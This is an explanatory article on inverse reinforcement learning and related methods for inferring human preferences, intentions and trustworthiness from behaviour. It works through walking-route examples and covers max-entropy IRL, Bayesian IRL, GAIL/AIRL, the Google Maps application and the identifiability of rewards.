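# Inferring human intentions and trustworthiness from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and related methods

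## Goals, intentions and trust as hidden causes of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer goals from behaviour. A program receives a record of what someone did, such as the routes a driver took across a city, and estimates which preferences would explain it. Related methods use similar evidence to estimate other things an observer cannot see: what a person believes, what they are trying to do at the moment, how far they trust a machine, and whether the machine can rely on them.

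All of these methods infer the causes of behaviour from the behaviour itself, which requires a model of how those causes produce it. The standard model in IRL is the Markov decision process.

### A walk to the station

Suppose a woman walks from her office to the station every evening. The main road takes two blocks and the way through the park takes three. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes her problem with five ingredients:

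- **States** are the situations she can be in, here the corner where she is standing.
- **Actions** are the moves open to her in each state.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. She may head for the park and find the gate locked.
- **A reward function**, R, scores situations or actions by how good they are for her.
- **A discount factor**, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value.

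Her policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward she can expect from following it:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Suppose arriving is worth 10 to her, a block of main road 0 and a block of park 0.5, with γ = 0.9. The road yields 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The park yields 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 for the walk and 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 for arriving, a total of 8.645, so she goes through the park. If γ drops to 0.5 and her tastes stay the same, she is more impatient and takes the road, which now yields 2.5 compared with 2.125 for the park.

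With more corners, adding up every route by hand becomes hopeless. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, set out the usual shortcut, Bellman's equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)], with the sum running over possible next states s′.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Once a computer has solved this equation for every state, the best action in each state is the one with the highest value.

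The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that bears on the decision. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that memory, habitual plans and information the analyst never sees can all break this assumption. If the woman avoids the park because someone followed her there last week, a state that records only which street corner she is on omits the reason for her choice.

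### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, mostly by trial and error. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the inverse problem in 1998, and Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) give his formulation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*. An observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if one is available.

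In the walker's case, the data are demonstrations, records of the corners she passed and the turns she took. Twenty evenings in the park would fit a liking for trees and a dislike of traffic equally well. They would also fit a mistaken belief that the main road is closed, in which case they would reveal very little about her tastes. Ruiz-Serra and Harré map the reward function to a person's desires and the person's model of the environment to their beliefs. Behaviour depends on both, so an observer has to assume something about the beliefs to infer the desires.

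### Preferences, intentions and two kinds of trust

In IRL, a preference is a fairly lasting fact about what a person wants, and the reward function represents it. An intention is what the person is trying to do now. The walker prefers quiet streets on every trip, but this evening she intends to reach the pharmacy before it closes, so she hurries down the main road. A program that concluded from this that she likes traffic would be mistaking her intention for a preference. An observer can learn a preference by averaging over months of walks, but a machine meant to help with an intention must guess it from a few steps, before the person has finished.

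Trust is easier to confuse, because the word can refer either to a person's trust in a machine or to the person's own trustworthiness. Suppose the woman's phone has a navigation app that suggests the main road. Her trust in the app determines whether she expects the suggestion to be good. The app also lets walkers report locked gates. Before it reroutes other people based on her report, it needs to estimate her trustworthiness, meaning whether she would bother to report a locked gate and whether she would be right. She could be a good or bad reporter whether or not she follows the app's suggestions.

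Philosophers and psychologists largely agree that trust is an attitude one party has towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025). Both depend on the task, since people may trust a colleague to check a budget but not to drive a van. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman divide the trustworthiness of humans in human-AI teams into whether they will do a task and whether they can. Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022) use the term "artificial trust" for the machine's belief about a human teammate's trustworthiness in *Assessing artificial trust in human-agent teams*. This belief can be mistaken, so a reliable person may get a low score.

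Nobody observes trust directly, but the app can log whether the woman took the road it suggested. This is reliance, the act of following or using the machine. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, treat trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and they give reasons why reliance is a poor measure of trust. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. And if the woman was going to take the main road in any case, her taking it shows nothing about what she thinks of the app.

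In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), eight graduate students in computer science compared correct and incorrect explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI, and were interviewed about where they turn for help. They trusted teaching assistants more but used AI more, because asking a teaching assistant risked embarrassment, while the AI was private and available at two in the morning. A system that treated each question as a sign of trust would have misjudged these students. The sample is tiny, and the study measured reliance by what students said they preferred, not by logs of what they did, but it is enough to show that heavy use can go with low trust.

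### Copying actions and knowing the goal

A machine can learn to imitate a person without inferring the person's goals. The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to demonstrations so that it predicts the person's action from the state, without modelling rewards. This is ordinary supervised learning. It is easy to set up and works well as long as the machine stays in situations like the recorded ones.

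The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference between cloning behaviour and inferring preferences with a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a certain intersection, but that doesn't tell it what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that infers preferences may learn that the expert favours high speed limits and few stop signs, and it can look for those on streets that appear in no demonstration. Cloning also suffers from compounding errors. A small mistake takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, where it has seen less data, so the next mistake is more likely and probably larger. Engineers can counter this by letting the clone act and asking the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, but then the expert has to remain available.

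*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a formal version of the contrast. Its clone copies the expert in every state the expert visited and picks actions uniformly at random in all the others, so it can behave meaninglessly in a new environment. The walker's clone would face this problem on the first evening the park gate was locked. A program that had inferred that she wants to reach the station and likes quiet could try the canal path instead.

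A machine can also use a person's goal when the two have different capabilities, even though the person's best policy may then be a bad one for the machine. A wheeled delivery robot that copied the woman's turns would stop at the park steps, but if it took her destination as its goal, it could plan a route around them.

Economists have used inferred preferences to predict the effects of national tax changes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little variation over time, so there is no record of how Danes behave under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated the car market under other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars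 and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Such extrapolation may be unreliable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says only that a reward can transfer to unseen conditions "in principle". Demonstrations from one fixed environment leave part of the reward undetermined, and that part may start to matter once the environment changes. As a remedy, the paper proposes choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates. Tran and colleagues warn that models in their own field can reproduce the paths people take without recovering their preferences, and that a reward that fits today's traffic may still fail to predict what drivers do after a new toll or a road closure. They found only limited evidence from actual interventions.

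Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student working with Russell at Berkeley, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018) that every learning method has some bias that governs how it generalises. The bias of IRL is to model the person as pursuing a goal. This lets it generalise well from a little data when people are pursuing one, but when they act from habit or confusion, it will generalise wrongly with equal confidence.

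### From shopping baskets to machine objectives

The idea of inferring what people want from their choices is much older than machine learning. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, with no measure of inner satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, we can infer that she prefers the first. If she is consistent, she will not choose the second when she can again afford both. Economists later called this approach revealed preference.

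Unlike a single purchase, much of life consists of choices that change what is possible later. John Rust extended the approach to such sequences in 1987, with a study of a maintenance superintendent in Madison, Wisconsin, who had to decide each month whether to replace a bus engine or keep running it. An optimal policy in an MDP generally picks one action in each state, but real people in the same recorded state do different things. To account for this, Rust built on earlier work by Daniel McFadden and added to each action's reward a random element that the decision maker sees and the analyst does not. The person still chooses the best option, but to the analyst the choices look like draws from a probability distribution, so the analyst can search for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. Economists call this structural estimation because it tries to recover the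 preferences and beliefs behind the behaviour, not just summarise it.

Russell's 1998 proposal came from machine learning. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended them for teaching machines skilled behaviour from examples and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. They also argued that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust show that the economics and machine learning traditions have since converged on closely related mathematics, though economists mostly want to predict the effects of policies and computer scientists to train machines. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended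 routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, took up IRL because objectives can be hard to write by hand. Chess is easy to score, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But for driving, as Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), a designer would have to list everything a good driver attends to and weight each item, including exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Anything the designer forgets gets no weight in the objective.

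Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot whose designer writes rewards for grass, gravel and gold. The robot then meets a kind of terrain the designer never considered, and the reward function gives no sensible guidance about it. In his view, the mathematics of AI had "put blinders on the field" by taking the objective as given. He also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure which tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises for it, as happens with test scores in schools.

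Inferring a reward function from behaviour avoids the need to list everything people care about, since they act on many concerns they would never think to write down. A driver who slows near a playground, for example, reveals part of the reward function without being asked. But an inferred reward is still an estimate, and a machine that optimises it hard is as exposed to Goodhart's law as one with a handwritten objective. Hadfield-Menell and Russell therefore built the machine's uncertainty about the true objective into the theory.

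## Recovering a reward function from demonstrations

An IRL algorithm takes a set of demonstrations and an MDP without a reward function, and returns either a reward function that would explain the demonstrations or a probability distribution over such functions. Most of the algorithms guess a reward function, compute how someone with that reward would behave, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjust the guess and repeat. They differ mainly in how they make the comparison, which is difficult because real people seldom behave optimally for any reward function an engineer can write down.

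### Ng and Russell's linear programme

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the person's whole policy and assumes it is optimal. If rewards depend only on the state, the observer has to find a list R with one number per state.

Let P* be the table of transition probabilities when she follows her policy, and Pₐ the table when she takes some other action a. For a fixed policy, Bellman's equation becomes V = R + γP*V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where V lists the value of every state and I is the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for her policy to be optimal: no other action may lead to better states on average, so P*V must be at least as large as PₐV in every state. Together these give

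(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The observer knows everything here except R, so these are linear inequalities in R. Unfortunately, many reward functions satisfy all of them, including a reward of zero everywhere, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently.

Ng and Russell choose among them by looking for the reward function under which her policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two safeguards. A cap on each state's reward stops the program from widening the margin indefinitely by scaling up all the rewards, and a penalty on the total size of the rewards favours solutions with few non-zero rewards. For a walker who always ends up at the station, the penalty would tend to produce a reward at the station and none elsewhere. A standard linear-programming solver can then find the reward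 function.

Ng and Russell also gave a version for when the observer has only some recorded trajectories instead of the person's full policy. As The Gradient explains, this version replaces the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as its noise level. The algorithm then has to find only one weight per feature. But all the versions still assume that the person behaves optimally. They also choose the widest margin for convenience, and nothing about people suggests that their true preferences are the ones that make their behaviour look most clearly superior.

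### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a more modest target. They wanted a machine that performs as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if the exact function remains unknown.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For any policy π, the feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

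μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The value of a policy is then simply w · μ(π). If a machine's feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, its value lies within ε of the expert's too, whatever the true weights are (as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1). The machine can therefore match the expert without knowing the weights. The algorithm goes as follows:

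1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The algorithm outputs a collection of policies. A person can inspect them and choose one, or the program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng proved that the numbers of rounds and demonstrations needed depend on the number of features, not the number of states. In a test on a 128-by-128 grid, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's recorded moves, and moved at random where none was recorded,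 needed far more demonstrations.

They also built a highway simulator, in which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 after a demonstration of polite driving and +0.234 after a demonstration of hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced each style but not every driving habit. The aggressive demonstrator spent about 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and about the same in the right lane, while the learned driver spent 32 per cent in the middle and 58 per cent on the right.

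Mixing policies is a strange way to describe a person who sometimes errs. If a walker goes through the park on three evenings out of five for no visible reason, a single optimal policy may not match her record. The program then has to combine several policies, and many combinations will fit. In 2006 Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published a refinement, maximum margin planning, which requires the demonstrated route to outscore each alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two routes. This method also has difficulty when no reward function makes the demonstration both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

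### Noisy choices and Bayes' rule

A more forgiving approach assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The usual formula is Boltzmann rationality, which machine-learning researchers also call the softmax rule:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow these values. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best action. Her choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so if one action is better than another by d, the odds of her choosing it over the other are e^(βd) to 1.

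Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined a rule of this kind with Bayes' theorem. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function before seeing any behaviour. Each observed action then raises the probability of the reward functions that made it likely:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose a walker can reach the station by a noisy street in 10 minutes or by a quiet one in 14. The observer thinks quiet is worth either 2 or 6 minutes of walking to her, with even odds, and sets β = 0.5. The noisy street has a value of −10. The quiet one has a value of −14 + 2 = −12 if quiet is worth 2 minutes to her, and −14 + 6 = −8 if it is worth 6. So for her the quiet street is either 2 minutes worse than the noisy one or 2 minutes better, and the softmax rule gives:

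P(quiet street | worth 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.5 × 2)) = 0.27

P(quiet street | worth 6) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × 2)) = 0.73

When she takes the quiet street, the probability that quiet is worth 6 minutes to her rises from 50 per cent to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73 per cent. Each further evening on the quiet street multiplies the odds by the same factor of about 2.7, so the probability reaches 88 per cent after two evenings and 95 per cent after three. One evening on the noisy street would then bring it back to 88 per cent.

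How fast the observer learns depends on β. With β = 0.1, the first quiet choice would have raised the probability only to 55 per cent, and with β = 2, to 98 per cent. An observer who overestimates how consistent people are will therefore become certain too fast. The observer can also only infer values that were included as candidates at the start, so if quiet is really worth 20 minutes to her, the observer will still become confident that it is worth 6.

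The output is a distribution, so it shows how uncertain the estimate is. This is the main advantage over the linear programme, which returns one answer without indicating how many others would have done as well. Rawat and Rust note that the margin method is a special case, because its answer is the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards of zero.

Checking every candidate reward function is impractical when there are more than a handful. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling technique that moves step by step through the possible reward functions and spends more time on the more probable ones. At each step, their algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes a small change to the rewards and must solve a planning problem to find the new values of all the actions before accepting or rejecting the change. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement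 Learning* (2024) instead samples the action values and computes the rewards from them. This takes much less computation because Bellman's equation gives the reward directly from the values. The method scales better than PolicyWalk and also works where states vary continuously, as a car's position does.

### Maximum entropy

Applying the softmax rule one action at a time has a subtler fault. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates it with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first street and then split. At A the driver has two equally good actions, so the rule gives each a probability of one half, and the two routes that share a street get only a quarter each. The same routes get different probabilities when driven from B to A. In larger networks, the best route may not even be the most probable one.

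Their remedy is to apply the exponential rule to whole paths. A path ζ with total feature counts f has probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where θ holds the reward weights, with β absorbed into them, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equally good routes now get equal probabilities. The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. This one is the most spread out of them, so it assumes nothing about the driver's habits beyond what the averages require. It also removes the need for arbitrary mixtures of policies.

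To fit the weights, the algorithm makes the observed paths as likely as possible. The slope of the log-likelihood L tells it which way to adjust each weight:

∇L(θ) = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

Suppose the walker takes the quiet street on 15 evenings out of 20, and the program currently estimates that quiet is worth 4 minutes to her, the same as the extra time the detour takes. With β = 0.5 as before, the model predicts that she takes the quiet street half the time. Observed minus expected is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the program raises the value of quiet. It stops at about 6.2 minutes, where the model also predicts 75 per cent. If she had taken the quiet street on all 20 evenings, no finite value would reproduce the observed frequency, and the estimate would keep rising until a penalty on large weights stopped it.

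A city has far too many paths to list, so the program computes the expected counts in two passes. A backward pass starts at the destination and works out how good each state is, and a forward pass starts at the origin and works out how often the model would visit each state. In the general form that later papers use, the backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

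V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), with the sum running over actions a.

This "soft" maximum replaces the plain one in the ordinary Bellman equation, and nothing else changes. Every decent option now adds to a state's value. In the example with three routes, with β = 1, the street that leads to two routes is now worth log 2 more than the street that leads to one. The driver takes the two-route street with probability two thirds, and each of the three routes has probability one third.

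Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described roads by type, speed, number of lanes and turns, fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real ones, and 53 per cent of the trips matched over at least nine tenths of their length. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 and 43.1 per cent, and using the action-by-action softmax to infer road costs gave 77.7 and 50.8 per cent. Inferring the drivers' preferences with either algorithm therefore gave most of the improvement on this test.

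The 2008 version handles chance only approximately. Because it spreads probability over whole paths, its entropy includes randomness in the outcomes of actions as well as in the person's choices, which biases the model towards risky choices. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected this with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices.

### The same formula in economics

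Economists had derived the softmax rule in a different way, through dynamic discrete choice models such as Rust's bus-engine study, in which each action carries a hidden extra reward. If these hidden rewards vary independently across decisions and actions and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the softmax formula gives the exact probability that an action is best, with 1/β as the scale of the hidden rewards. The average value of the best action is then exactly the soft Bellman value. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust conclude that under these assumptions the economists' model and maximum causal entropy IRL are nearly the same.

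The two fields explain the randomness differently. Economists assume the walker always does what is best for her. When she takes the noisy street, it may be for a reason the analyst can't see, such as rain or needing to buy milk. In the IRL literature, the policy itself is random because the model adds a bonus for entropy, as if people liked to keep their choices unpredictable. Rawat and Rust see no obvious reason why anyone would care about this. They also mention a third interpretation, by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which people choose imperfectly because it takes effort to find out how good the options are. Bayesian IRL treats the randomness as mistakes.

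For example, if quiet is worth 6 minutes to the walker, her better route has a value of −8, but the soft Bellman value of her choice is about −7.4. An economist would interpret the extra 0.6 minutes as what she gains by seeing the day's conditions before she decides, while under the entropy reading it is a bonus for being unpredictable.

*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) applies the economists' interpretation to drivers in a large Brazilian city and derives maximum entropy IRL as a special case.

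We cannot tell from her choices alone which reading is right, since the formulas predict the same behaviour. But the difference would matter for a navigation app designed to help her. Steering her back to the quiet street would be a nuisance if she takes the noisy one because she needs milk, but she might be grateful if she takes it out of absent-mindedness.

### Google Maps

Road networks suit these methods because the map already specifies where each turn leads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applied IRL to a worldwide network of about 200 million states, dividing the world into regions and fitting a separate reward model to each. One practical advantage of learning rewards instead of copying behaviour was that a single reward per road segment serves all destinations, while a policy has to specify the right turn for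 every combination of place and destination. Ordinary route-finding software can also use the rewards immediately.

Barnes and colleagues' algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, treats drivers as softmax planners for the first H steps of a trip and assumes that they follow the best route from there. It reduces to maximum margin planning when H = 0, to Bayesian IRL's action rule when H = 1, and to maximum entropy when H has no limit. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that real drivers may plan this way, weighing nearby options more carefully than distant ones.

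The reported gain of 16 to 24 per cent in route quality is an increase in how often the program's best route was identical to the one the driver took, on trips it had not trained on. The researchers compared its routes with ones that minimised predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of trips, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in only nine metropolitan areas.

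A route that differs from the driver's by one short street counts as a complete miss. Measured instead by how much the two routes overlap, the worldwide gain for cars was smaller, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent. Neither measure shows whether drivers arrived sooner or liked the routes better. All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so some drivers may have been following the app's earlier advice.

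The results for cars in the nine areas show where the improvement came from:

| How the program chose routes | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| Inferred weights on road features | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| The same algorithm with a neural network and a separate parameter for every road segment | 50.3% | 70.9% |

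Inferring weights on general features accounts for a little over a third of the gain in exact matches. Much of the rest depends on parameters that each apply to a single stretch of road and provide no information about roads elsewhere. Some of these parameters don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The program cancelled the mistake by giving that stretch a large positive reward, which gave drivers a better route. As in Pittsburgh, the choice of IRL algorithm mattered little. The new algorithm beat the next best by about 0.2 percentage points, and for two-wheelers the difference could easily have been chance.

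Maximum entropy also proved unstable at scale, where the training error sometimes rose sharply when rewards came close to zero. If extra distance carries almost no penalty, the number of roundabout routes grows faster than their individual probabilities shrink, and the sums over routes no longer converge. Barnes and colleagues proved exactly when this happens and controlled it with careful starting values and small steps. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

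### Adversarial methods

Classic maximum entropy IRL needs the transition probabilities and a list of all the states, which are not given for a robot's joints. It also solves a full planning problem each time it adjusts the reward weights. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, relaxed these requirements. It represents the reward with a neural network, estimates the expected features from sampled trajectories, and improves the policy only slightly between reward updates.

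The same year, Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Two models train against each other. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that they came from the expert. Rawat and Rust give the objective as

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where H is the policy's entropy and λ its weight. Training repeats three steps:

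1. Run the policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these records from the expert's.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

GAIL needs only samples of behaviour and yields a policy, but it does not yield a usable reward function. The best possible discriminator outputs d_E / (d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are how often the expert and the policy visit a given state and take a given action there. Once the policy matches the expert, the output is one half everywhere, so every action scores the same. Before that point, the scores depend on how the training environment works, because the environment affects which states the expert and the policy visit.

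Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in 2018 to recover a reward that would survive a change of environment. They gave the discriminator a fixed structure:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, g serves as the reward. The function h is meant to capture the value a state has because of what it leads to. Reaching the park gate is good for the walker only because the park lies behind it, so the gate's value should go into h. If someone locks the gate, a reward function that leaves out this value will not lead her there.

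Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The GAIL policy failed completely, but the robot learned a new crawling gait using the AIRL reward. The proof that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, holds only if each action has a deterministic outcome and the reward depends on the state alone. Rawat and Rust point out that economic choices rarely meet these conditions, since people care about an action's cost as well as the state it leads to.

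### Cheaper and steadier training

Adversarial training is notoriously unstable. The policy is trained on a reward that keeps changing in response to it, and small errors in either can disrupt both. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) builds on non-adversarial methods, which alternate between one round of policy improvement and one small adjustment of the reward. Both steps aim to make the expert's actions more likely. This takes far less computation than training a full policy for every candidate reward, but a badly chosen adjustment can still make the fit worse.

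Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how well a new reward function will explain the expert's behaviour, given how far it departs from the old one. Their procedure changes the reward only when this bound guarantees an improvement, so the fit never gets worse between steps. They present this as the first formal guarantee of stability for IRL. The guarantee assumes that the best policy for each reward is computed exactly, which is unrealistic for a complicated robot, so the version they run uses adaptive step sizes to approximate it. This version matched or beat the leading alternatives on simulated robots and on records of real animal behaviour.

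Economists have also tried to reduce this computation. Their classic method, the nested fixed point algorithm, solves the soft Bellman equation again for every set of preferences it tests. Rawat and Rust write that Oğuz and Bray (2026) removed this inner loop by rewriting the equation, and reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

Other new methods avoid modelling the environment. They use the softmax formula in reverse, to infer differences in value from how often each option is chosen. If the walker takes the quiet street three times as often as the noisy one, its value must be higher by (log 3)/β. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combine this with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement-learning technique that estimates long-run values from recorded steps, one transition at a time, so they don't need to estimate the transition probabilities.

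Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) train one neural network to estimate the value of each action and another to estimate the value of what follows. The reward is the first estimate minus the discounted second estimate. They prove that the training reaches the best solution overall, provided the networks are flexible enough to represent the true values and the analyst knows the reward of one action in each state. They also show that methods like GAIL leave values undetermined in states the expert never visited.

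Rawat and Rust warn that methods without a model of the environment implicitly assume that people's expectations match what actually happens. A walker who avoided a park because they wrongly believed its gate was locked would therefore seem to dislike the park.

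## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Demonstrations usually do not identify the reward function, even when the observer has the right model of the human and knows exactly how the environment works.

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. It makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies all of Ng and Russell's inequalities, and an observer who assumes only that people behave optimally can never rule it out.

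Boltzmann rationality rules out the all-zero reward function, because a walker with zero rewards would choose at random. Noisy choices can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, if the observer models the noise correctly. If a perfectly optimal walker always accepts a 4-minute detour for a quiet street, quiet is worth at least 4 minutes to her, but it could be worth 5 or 50. If she is Boltzmann-rational, how often she accepts the detour shows how much better it is for her than the direct route.

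Even so, her choices reveal only differences between the options in each state. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count how many numbers in the reward function this leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they supply only k − 1 independent numbers per state, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In a neighbourhood of 100 corners with three turns at each, an observer would have 200 known quantities and 300 unknown rewards.

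### Two junctions

The rationality coefficient β adds another unknown. In the earlier example, the quiet street took 4 minutes longer than the noisy one, and a walker who valued quiet at 6 minutes, with β = 0.5, took it 73 per cent of the time. If quiet is worth only 5 minutes to the walker and β = 1, the quiet street is better by 1 minute, and the probability of taking it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1 × 1)), also 73 per cent.

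Let q be the number of minutes that quiet is worth to her. Every pair of q and β for which β(q − 4) = 1 gives this result. If we watched her at the same junction for years, we could estimate the 73 per cent more precisely, but we still couldn't tell whether she likes quiet more and chooses carelessly or likes it less and chooses carefully.

A second junction, where the quiet street takes 8 minutes longer, separates the two explanations:

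| Detour for the quiet street | Quiet worth 6 minutes, β = 0.5 | Quiet worth 5 minutes, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 73% | 73% |
| 8 minutes | 27% | 5% |

Over 20 evenings at the second junction, the first explanation predicts about five quiet walks and the second about one. If she takes the quiet street 27 per cent of the time, then β(q − 8) = −1. Subtracting this from β(q − 4) = 1 gives 4β = 2, so β = 0.5 and q = 6.

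This calculation assumes that quiet is worth the same at both junctions. In a model with a separate parameter for every street, like the largest Google Maps model, the second junction would add a new unknown and provide no more information about the first.

It also measures rewards in minutes of walking, which fixes the unit. Without a fixed unit, doubling every reward and halving β would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Because behaviour cannot separate the scale of the rewards from β, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) follows the usual practice of setting the equivalent of β to 1 and accepting whatever units result.

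### Potential shaping

The n free numbers have a simple interpretation. Give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward whenever the person moves from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole journey, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the journey ends, the final state needs a potential of zero. The value of every policy from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices don't change either, because the value of every action in a state shifts by the same amount and the softmax rule depends only on differences between these values.

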